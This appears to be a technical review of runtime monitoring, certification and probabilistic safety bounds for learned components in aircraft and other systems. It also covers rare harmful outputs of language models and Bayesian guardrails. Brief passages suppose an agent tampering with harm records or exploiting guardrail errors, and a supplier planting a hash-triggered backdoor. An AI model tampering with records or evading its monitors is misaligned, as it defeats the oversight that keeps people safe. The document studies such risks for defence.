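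Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a demonstration for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. The network estimates the position of the centre line from camera pictures, and three conventional monitors estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from it:

- The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocity measurements.
- Another looks for the painted line with traditional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
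- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves when neither of the others is available. It starts from their best estimate.

A selector picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands normal speed, slow or halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs of correctness.

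The team deliberately tested the design with badly trained networks. At four in the afternoon they ran a network trained only on morning pictures, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon pictures. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. A few runs cannot establish how often the architecture would fail, but using bad networks is the right kind of test because containment is supposed to work however bad the network is.

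The team then moved on to collision avoidance in flight, using a network from Boeing. It appears to be the one described in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023). The network in that paper learned by trial and error over about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying. It plans a route of 20 points, 20 seconds apart, around the other aircraft and back to the original course, so a monitor can check the whole plan before the aircraft follows any of it. In more than 10,000 further simulations, the network succeeded 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider a 2% failure rate too high for the network to work without a safety layer.

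In the design that Cofer presents, a conventional planner produces a backup route. The assurance layer predicts the paths of both aircraft under each plan and checks whether they would stay well clear of each other. A selector then passes on either the network's plan or the backup. The demonstration covered encounters from various directions, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. Osipychev and colleagues report that Boeing's live demonstration took place in Washington State in 2021 and used a single-engine Cessna Caravan. According to Cofer, run-time assurance guaranteed that no unintended behaviour occurred in the flight demonstration.

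The flights partly support that claim. They show that the monitor, switch and backup work together on a real aircraft, and that the layer can handle one defective network. The guarantee for every other defect must come from the rule and its assumptions. One assumption is that the encounter begins in V. In most of the network's failures in simulation, the other aircraft started so close that Osipychev and colleagues consider the conflict inevitable, so no backup could have prevented those failures.

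NASA has tried a similar arrangement on small drones. In the flight tests described by Ancel (2024), the safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot. They estimated risk during the flight and could carry out emergency actions automatically or through the pilot.

In June 2026 the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed several ways of reducing the risk from learned components, including run-time assurance and contingency management. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that safety assurance still needs significant advances before learned components can go into safety-critical aircraft systems, so the FAA does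 not yet treat run-time monitoring as sufficient.

### Shields and larger safe regions

A *shield* is a close relative of Simplex. Instead of handing control to a backup for a while, it replaces each unsafe command with a safe one and leaves the network in charge. To decide which commands are safe, a shield often uses a *barrier function*, a formula that must never fall below zero. For the braking vehicle, a suitable formula is

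h = gap − speed² / 10

which gives the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. A shield would reduce any acceleration that could make h negative within the next period.

For more complicated systems, engineers may not know a suitable formula for the barrier function, and researchers have trained neural networks to provide one. A learned barrier function can itself be wrong. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that an earlier shield used barrier functions that nobody had formally verified, so it offered no guarantee of correctness. The paper's method verifies the learned function during operation, for a limited time ahead, and needs no advance preparation.

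Other work tries to make monitors less restrictive. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a Simplex monitor can give the network only as much freedom as the backup's certified region allows. Their method calculates this region during operation from the current conditions, and switches between several backups to enlarge it. If the vehicle above could confirm that it was on a dry road and could brake at 8 m/s², the network could drive to within 7.5 metres of the obstacle, instead of the 14.0 metres needed if the monitor always assumes a wet road. The shorter distance is safe only if the monitor judges the road correctly. Jäger and colleagues tested their method on path-following for mobile robots. It stayed safe when they injected faults, and it successfully shielded a controller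 that had learned by imitation.

The safe set can exclude more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a car could still complete its mission after a command, without entering restricted areas or exceeding its remaining budget. Such a monitor could reject a turn into an empty one-way street if the only way out led through a restricted area, while a monitor that checked only for collisions would allow it.

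*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) relies on the Simplex architecture to close the gap that testing and verification leave. Whether the architecture can do this depends largely on what its monitor can observe.

### When the monitor cannot see the danger

The braking rule depends on an accurate measurement of the gap. Suppose a person stands 15 metres ahead, but the perception network misses them and reports the nearest obstacle at 60 metres. If the monitor takes the gap from that network, it will correctly apply the rule to the wrong distance and accept every command until the vehicle hits the person.

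The taxi demonstration avoids this problem because GPS and inertial sensors can measure the aircraft's position without the camera. Few perception tasks have such an independent source. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guarding learned components over trusting them, but they concede that guards often need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, for instance to detect other vehicles. They propose guarding those guards in turn with simpler or different systems, until the last layer consists of conventional systems that engineers can assure. Cofer also leaves open whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

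A monitor can sometimes do a simpler task than the network. For example, a laser scanner can measure that something solid is 15 metres ahead without recognising it as a person. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses the Simplex architecture within the perception system and lets the learned and safety parts work together more closely than in earlier designs. The paper argues for combining different algorithms or sensors because identical copies of a learned component tend to fail together. But some dangers, such as lane markings that are no longer valid, have no simple physical sign that a laser scanner could measure.

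### Three estimates that agree on a wrong value

The 2026 runway system relies on comparison instead of an independent measurement. Its three perception subsystems use cameras on the nose and both wings, and under the requirement from Paul and colleagues, the flight management system announces a failure when all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. Taken literally, the rule has these effects:

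| Estimates from the three subsystems | Does the system announce a failure? |
|---|---|
| One is wrong and two are correct | No |
| Two are wrong by the same amount and one is correct | No, and a majority vote would choose the wrong value |
| All three are wrong by the same amount | No |
| All three differ for 9 cycles, then two agree | No |
| All three differ for 10 cycles | Yes |

The rule doesn't need to catch a single wrong estimate if the flight management system follows the other two. The second and third rows are the dangerous cases. A stricter rule that reacted to any disagreement would catch the second but still miss the third.

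The probability of the third case depends on what the three networks have in common. Paul and colleagues describe only one trained network in their study. Its training pictures came from a simulated camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft, on one runway. If all three subsystems run copies of this network, they have the same weights and the same gaps in their training data. The nose and left-wing cameras would also supply pictures from angles missing from that data.

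Engineers could train a separate network for each camera, but the networks would still share weaknesses if they all processed images the same way. Each picture is cropped and divided into 128 boxes, and only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box is kept. Snow along one edge of the runway could therefore outshine the painted lines in all three pictures. Darkness also affects all three cameras, and the network's error was already several times larger at night. The three camera positions do help against local faults, such as a dirty lens or a broken camera.

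The delay before the announcement also matters, but Paul and colleagues do not say how long a cycle lasts. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 m/s would cover 60 metres before the announcement. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the training pictures were taken, it would cover 600 metres. They chose redundancy as a simple, notional example and acknowledge that other methods exist, so a real design might well do better.

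### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that a network makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and that its monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors. If the misses have nothing to do with the causes of the errors, a dangerous error gets through once in a million uses. Now suppose that 5% of the errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as darkness. The probability of an undetected error becomes

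0.001 · (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.001) ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. The shared 5% accounts for nearly all of this. Even if the engineers improved the monitor so that it missed only 1 in a million of the other errors, about 50 in a million would still get through. To reach 1 in a billion with this network, they would have to reduce the shared fraction from 5% to less than 1 in a million errors.

Engineers in other fields face the same problem. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence is *design diversity*, which means using systems that different people designed in different ways.

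John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this defence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more inputs. Six programs never failed, and the others gave the right answer on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such inputs.

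Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones. The experiment shows that engineers cannot multiply failure rates together just because separate teams wrote the programs. Diversity is still useful, since a comparison catches every error that the other programs do not share.

Learned models can have the same weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even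 when they shared neither. Language models are very different from a network with 160 neurons, so the 60% figure does not apply to the runway system. But the result undermines the assumption that models from different suppliers make independent errors.

Engineers could measure the shared fraction for the runway system directly by recording landings with all three cameras, finding the pictures on which one network is badly wrong, and counting how often another is wrong by a similar amount. This count would be better evidence of how well the disagreement rule works than three separate accuracy scores, but it would miss shared causes of error that never appear in the recordings.

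### What false alarms cost

A monitor that rejects every command will never miss an error, but it makes the network useless. Even rare false alarms add up over many checks. If a monitor checks an aircraft's steering ten times a second for 30 seconds of each landing, and each check has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will intervene unnecessarily in 26% of landings. Waiting for ten disagreements in a row, as the runway system does, removes most brief false alarms but delays the response to a real error.

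Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may give more false alarms. This is reasonable when an intervention is harmless, but an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the way of the next one. If a monitor stops 1 landing in 1,000 unnecessarily, and 1 in 10,000 of those stops leads to an accident, the monitor causes 1 accident in 10 million landings. It is well worth having if the network alone would cause 1 in 100,000, but it makes landings about ten times as dangerous if the network alone would cause only 1 in 100 million.

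Cofer's taxi demonstration includes a slow command to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A separate check on whether the camera images resemble the training data helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed.

False alarms are especially hard to avoid when the monitor relies on an out-of-distribution detector. In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues compared several detectors on controllers that had learned by trial and error. They found it difficult to distinguish harmless unfamiliar situations from potentially unsafe ones, and showed that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how the evaluator defines an unknown situation. An ideal monitor would not intervene when the controller can still do its job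 in a slightly changed environment.

Repeated switching is another problem. The vehicle might brake for one period, return control to the network, accelerate, and brake again 0.1 seconds later. Jäger and colleagues report that safety filters can introduce this *chattering*, and Brat and Pai require switching to be stable. One remedy is to return control only when the gap is larger than the one that triggered braking, such as 15 metres instead of 11.4.

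### When there is no safe state to switch to

A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep flying. The Boeing demonstration had one because a conventional planner could also find a route around the other aircraft. If engineers use a network because no conventional method can do the task, they may have no backup of this kind.

The runway system has this problem. Announcing a failure signals to the flight management system that the estimates are unreliable, but the aircraft is still moving fast and needs steering. Unless a pilot or another system can take over, the announcement replaces one catastrophic failure with another. In one of Paul and colleagues' two scenarios, no human can take over. A backup based on GPS and inertial sensors, like the monitors in Cofer's taxi demonstration, could take over if it were accurate enough to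 keep the aircraft on the runway until it stopped.

A backup may only need to keep the system safe until help arrives. Suppose a car's backup can follow its lane for 10 seconds using its last good map of the road, and a driver needs 8 seconds to take over. The monitor must then accept only commands that leave at least 8 seconds of safe driving. If the driver has fallen asleep, the set V is smaller than the one the monitor uses, and the guarantee no longer holds.

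## Can the probability of harm be bounded without certifying every output?

Engineers who have neither a proof nor a safe backup can return to the probabilistic reading of innocuity and try to show that p, the probability of harm per use, is tolerably low. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on p, but it applies only to a component that has passed every test, and a camera network will normally fail some. The harms that matter most may also be too rare to appear in any practical test.

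### Choosing when to give no answer

Letting a flawed component *abstain*, or withhold an output when its uncertainty is high, can make it less harmful. Suppose each picture given to a runway network has a doubt score, and the network gives no estimate when the score is above a limit. A stricter limit removes more of the harmful estimates but also some good ones, so the engineers need to know how strict to make it.

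Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing a setting like this from data. Let λ be the level of caution, so that a larger λ means more abstention. The engineers collect n calibration cases, here landings for which they know the aircraft's true position. For each λ, they calculate R(λ), the share of these cases in which the component would have given a harmful estimate. They then install the smallest λ for which

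n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The probability that the component gives a harmful estimate in the next case is then at most α.

If k of the n cases remain harmful, the left side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 cases and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9. If the network would give 30 harmful estimates without a filter, the engineers raise λ until no more than 9 remain. For a target of one in a million, even k = 0 requires at least 999,999 cases. With fewer cases, the rule defaults to the most cautious setting, at which the component never answers.

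The rule therefore needs about as much data as ordinary testing. Its advantage is that it works for any network, however poor, and gives engineers a usable setting rather than a failed test.

The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, which means that the 999 calibration cases and the next real one are equally likely to have come in any order. If the engineers could see all 1,000 cases, they could choose the least cautious setting that left at most 10 of them harmful. The next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that it would be one of the harmful ones is at most 1%. Because the engineers can't see the next case, they count it as harmful and allow at most 9 harmful cases among the other 999. This makes their setting at least as cautious as the one they would have chosen after seeing all 1,000, and extra caution never turns a harmless case into a harmful one, so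 the 1% bound still holds.

As in ordinary testing, each case should be a separate landing, because similar pictures from one landing break exchangeability.

### Why a 1% guarantee is an average

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over the next case. Some calibration sets contain fewer harmful cases than usual by chance, which leads engineers to choose too lax a setting. If 9 of 999 calibration cases remain harmful and the doubt scores have no ties, the true harm rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and exceeds 1.57% for 5% of them. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the installed setting can therefore claim only that its harm rate is at most 1.57%.

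The same spread appears in practice. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a network that marks growths in pictures of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of a growth's pixels on average. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the network missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the miss rate must have exceeded 10% in many individual splits even though the average met the target.

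The guarantee also averages over situations. If 2% of landings take place at night, the component could give a harmful estimate on half of all night landings and still meet a 1% target. The target is a share of all uses, including those in which the component gives no estimate. If it gives estimates only half the time, up to 2% of them may be harmful.

### When silence does harm, or conditions change

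More caution doesn't always reduce harm. For the runway system, a missing estimate just after touchdown can be as catastrophic as a wrong one. A stricter limit then replaces some harmful estimates with missing ones that are also harmful, and the guarantee no longer holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if more caution can increase harm, the rule can produce a setting that is almost as bad as possible, whatever the target.

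They suggest counting a case as harmful at a given setting if it would be harmful at that setting or any stricter one. This repair doesn't help the runway system, because the component never answers at the strictest setting. Every landing that needs an estimate would therefore count as harmful at every setting.

Later work tries to avoid the requirement that harm fall as caution increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) divides the original proof into two steps. The first shows that the choice of setting is *stable*, roughly meaning that one extra case hardly affects it, and the second derives the guarantee from stability. Only the first step uses the requirement, so a rule that is stable for another reason can also have a guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) faces the same problem when it applies a caution setting to an agent's choice of actions.

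Exchangeability also fails when service differs from calibration. If the engineers know how the two differ, they can weight each calibration case by the frequency of such cases in service divided by their frequency in calibration. Suppose again that night landings make up 10 of the 1,000 calibration cases but half of the landings in service. Each night case gets a weight of 50 and each day case about 0.5. When the next landing is at night, the rule must allow for one harmful case of weight 50 in a total of about 1,050, or 4.8%. With a 1% target, the component would never give an estimate at night, even if all 10 night calibration cases were harmless.

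For shifts that nobody can describe in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound based on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the simplest case, where all calibration cases come from one distribution and the next case comes from another, the probability of harm rises by at most the distance between them. If 2% of runways in service have snow along one edge and none in the calibration set do, the distance is at least 2%, and a 1% guarantee becomes 3% at best. To keep a guarantee of one in a million, engineers would have to show that the two distributions differ by less than about one in a million, which is no easier than measuring the harm itself.

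### Searching for failures

Rare failures take a long time to turn up by chance, so engineers also search for them. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator to find the most likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The testers searched for the most likely near-collisions in encounters between two or three aircraft and reported the results to the developers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used the method to look for inconsistencies in the paths a flight management system predicts. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

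In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues searched for failures of a network that steers a simulated aircraft down a runway. Their tool builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next test, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The network did well between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., but its success rate then dropped sharply because the wing cast a shadow on the runway. A small black square added to the picture to simulate dirt on the lens had little effect in most places but a large one near the horizon and the front wheel.

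Developers can use such results to decide what to fix, but the share of failed tests is not an estimate of p, because the search produces failures far more often than they occur in service. If 300 of 1,000 searched runs fail, the failure rate in service could still be one in a million.

### Correcting for the search

*Importance sampling* turns a deliberately skewed set of tests into an estimate of p. If a situation x has probability s(x) in service and t(x) in the tests, each harmful test counts as s(x)/t(x) of a failure instead of one:

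p ≈ (1/n) · (sum of s(x)/t(x) over the harmful tests)

Suppose that wet nights make up 1 in 10,000 landings, and that a network does harm on 20% of them and never otherwise, so p is 1 in 50,000. In 1,000 ordinary simulated landings, the engineers would have a 98% chance of seeing no harm at all. Instead, they simulate wet nights half the time. This is 5,000 times too often, so each harmful wet night counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 100 of the 1,000 landings will be harmful, which gives

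100 · (1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000, the correct answer. The typical error is about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.5 million landings to be as precise.

Now suppose the engineers overlooked another hazard, snow along one edge, which occurs on 1 in 10,000 landings and always leads to harm. The true p is then 6 in 50,000. Because wet nights take up half the simulated landings, snow appears only half as often as in reality, and there is a 95% chance that 1,000 landings include none. In that case, the engineers would again estimate 1 in 50,000, which is six times too low. In the other 5% of cases, a snowy landing counts as two failures and raises the estimate to about 1 in 500, which is 17 times too high. Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many runs, but in this example every run would be badly wrong. If the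 simulator can't produce snow at all, more runs won't correct the estimate.

The method also needs the right value of s(x). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a network fails to detect a runway during an approach. It assumes that approach angles follow a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, so about 1 in 32,000 approaches would be steeper than 5 degrees. If the true standard deviation were 0.7 degrees, these steep approaches would be nearly 70 times as common. The paper suggests learning the curve from flight records, but records contain few extreme approaches.

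Importance sampling can also deal with randomness in the outputs. A language model may refuse the same harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Another model judges which answers are harmful, so that model's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

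Each of these estimates holds only for one exact wording of a request. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one hostile request was 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases of that request.

### Why an empty search proves little

If a random search finds no failure, the zero-failure bound applies. If a search through every possible input finds none, that amounts to a proof. A guided search that finds none supports neither conclusion, because engineers rarely know how likely it was to find a failure if one existed, so they can't calculate a bound on the probability of failure from the result.

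*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic scrambling of the data into 256 bits. No feasible search will find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. Treating the output as random gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

A less extreme version could matter in practice. Suppose a component did harm whenever the first 20 bits of such a hash were all zero, or about once in a million inputs. Inputs that nearly cause harm would look no different from any others, so nothing could guide a search toward the harmful ones. In 10,000 attempts, the search would find no harmful input 99% of the time. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function, but a malicious supplier could plant something like it.

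### Estimating events too rare to sample

In the hash example, we can estimate the probability of an event even though no search can produce it. Wu and Hilton study the general problem of estimating probabilities that are too small for random sampling, which they call *low-probability estimation*. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight fixed recipes, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, and each event was that one particular word fragment became the model's top prediction. The events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each recipe and model, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

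Two of their methods used importance sampling. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations without needing an example of the event. The better of these last two splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n real runs yield n² artificial ones. This is valid only if the parts are independent. If rare values tend to occur in both parts together, the estimate is unreliable, as it is when someone multiplies the error rates of a network and a monitor that share causes of error.

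In Wu and Hilton's 2024 comparison, importance sampling did best, followed by the splitting method. But they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other events, and engineers would not have those probabilities in practice.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods with a score that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The splitting method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the event in stages and multiplies their probabilities, so nine stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give 1 in a billion. It was less biased than the splitting method, but its errors varied more from event to event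 and included some severe underestimates.

The staged method usually scored better than the splitting method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but the splitting method could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. The heavier penalty suits an argument for innocuity, because an overestimate leads to unnecessary work while an underestimate can put a dangerous component into service.

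The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since developed a method that runs no samples through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and approximate how each layer changes it. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method estimated probabilities of roughly 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Ordinary sampling with that budget would almost always estimate the probability as zero.

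These networks had random weights, though, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. Wu and colleagues leave open how to handle trained networks and input distributions that have no formula. Both problems apply to a runway network, which has trained weights and takes camera pictures as input.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous inputs in a test to the worse ones that more users would find. For each request, they measure an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, −ln Q(n) falls by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

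For example, suppose that Q(100) is e⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 9 million, and Q(1,000) is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, Q(10,000) is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, and Q(100,000) is e⁻², or about 14%. A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answer, but the worst of 100,000 requests would produce one about 14% of the time.

Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values in each test. They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecast was too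 low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the data.

The method's estimates are useful for deciding where to look next, but they are too low a third of the time, so they do not give an upper bound. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, though they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it.

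Angell and colleagues later tested a similar forecast with their more direct estimates of harm. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, used a random 30% of the paraphrases to make the forecast, and checked it on the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained paraphrases of the same requests.

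The runway network gives the same estimate each time it receives the same picture, so its elicitation probabilities would all be 0 or 1. Engineers could instead extrapolate from the sizes of its errors. Suppose 1 landing in 100 has an error above 1 metre and 1 in 1,000 has an error above 1.5 metres. If errors keep getting ten times rarer with each further half-metre, engineers would predict an error above 4 metres once in 100 million landings. But if snow along one edge causes a 6-metre error once in 100,000 landings, that prediction is too low by a factor of 1,000. Engineers could not foresee this from the smaller errors, because those have different causes.

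### The most worrying theory that is still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from uncertainty about causes. It considers a list of theories, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. Each theory has a prior probability, and observations raise or lower it by Bayes' theorem. Before an agent acts, a guardrail finds the most worrying theory that is still plausible given the evidence, and rejects the action if that theory gives too high a probability of harm.

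The vehicle with the braking monitor shows the difference from taking an average. It travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 52 metres away, and its network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. There are three theories about the road:

| Theory | Probability now | Distance needed to stop after the command | Does the command lead to a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, braking at 8 m/s² | 90% | 7.5 m | No |
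| Wet, braking at 4 m/s² | 9% | 14.0 m | No |
| Icy, braking at 1 m/s² | 1% | 53.0 m | Yes |

The average probability of harm is 1%, so a guardrail that tolerates 2% would accept the command. If the road is icy, the vehicle then crashes, although braking at once would have stopped it in 50 metres.

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. This fraction is 9/99, or about 9%, for the wet road and 1% for the icy road. The guardrail therefore excludes the icy road and accepts the command if α is 5%, but includes the icy road and brakes if α is 0.5%.

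If α is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) among the plausible theories τ

"Small enough" means that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the engineers gave the icy road a prior of 1% and want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.0005. An advantage over the conformal rule is that the observations don't need to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations, but it holds only after an unspecified number of them.

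The guarantee depends on the true theory being on the list. If nobody included ice, its prior is zero and no α will work. An incomplete list of failure conditions leaves the same gap. The engineers also don't know which theory is true, so they must choose α for the least probable one they want to cover. With a million equally probable theories and 95% confidence, α has to be below 5 in 100 million.

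Such a small α makes the guardrail very cautious. The vehicle must behave as if the road were icy until the evidence has almost ruled out ice. A gentle test of the brakes might quickly show whether the road is icy, but other worrying theories may be impossible to test safely.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories. The game has 1,024 equally probable theories, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. The theorem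 therefore gives strong protection only when the guardrail is so cautious that the agent earns little reward.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio and colleagues offer their bound as a step towards *guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. The programme calls for a *world model* that predicts the effects of actions, a *safety specification* that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* that checks actions or whole systems against both. The braking monitor already has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the equation of motion, its specification forbids hitting the obstacle, and its verifier calculates the stopping distance. Dalrymple and colleagues want comparable guarantees for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and could act dangerously.

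A verifier can't detect a mistake in the world model or the specification. The braking monitor, for example, fails if the road is more slippery than in its world model. Khlaaf and Ryan object to formal specifications for driverless cars because nobody can write down everything the cars might perceive. Their objection is stronger for a system that acts across the whole economy. The programme's supporters can reply that a guarantee can be probabilistic, and that using a set of weighted theories is less demanding than requiring a single correct model. But the set must still include a theory that is right about the danger. Bengio and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

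Their approach doesn't require developers to define harm explicitly, but it does need a source of data about harm, which they leave to future work. Even with such data, one theory may predict when harm *happens*, and another when somebody *records* it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An agent that follows the second theory might tamper with the records. A cautious guardrail retains both theories, so it can block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

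The remaining obstacle is computation. A realistic theory of the world is too large to write out, and no computer could update the probabilities of all such theories exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate these probabilities and to find the most worrying plausible theory. The guardrail would then depend on a learned component that makes errors, and they ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit those errors.

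## What do standards and regulators ask for?

A developer who has a proof, a monitor or a bound on the probability of harm still needs a regulator to accept it. Some of the documents a regulator works from are law. Others are industry standards that the regulator recognises as one way to comply with the law, but applicants may propose another. Guidance and drafts indicate what a regulator will probably want, and research reports are not binding on anyone. For learned components in aircraft, almost everything written so far is guidance, a draft or research.

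For large American airliners, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable. The rule applies to both neural networks and valves, and it doesn't prescribe how to show compliance for either.

### DO-178C: absence on paper, process in practice

DO-178C, written by an international committee, fills that gap for ordinary software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA and EASA each accept it, through their own guidance, as the definitive means of compliance for aircraft software. A level A program must meet 71 objectives and a level D program 26. None of these objectives is a failure rate, and the standard states that reaching a given level does not imply any particular failure rate.

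DO-178C addresses unintended functions part by part. If tracing or structural coverage turns up code that no configuration needs, the developer has to remove it. Code that only another configuration needs may stay if the developer shows that it cannot run by accident. The aim is to ensure that unintended functions are absent, but the accepted evidence is mostly a record that the work was done properly. A neural network can meet the coverage requirement with a single image, so this evidence reveals very little about a network's unintended behaviour.

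### The FAA: one project at a time

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the roadmap sets out seven guiding principles but no detailed certification rules. One principle limits the first approvals to "learned" models, which stay fixed after installation instead of continuing to learn in service. Another is to begin with narrow functions of low criticality. Where existing methods don't fit, the FAA decides for each project what the applicant has to show and records it in an *issue paper*.

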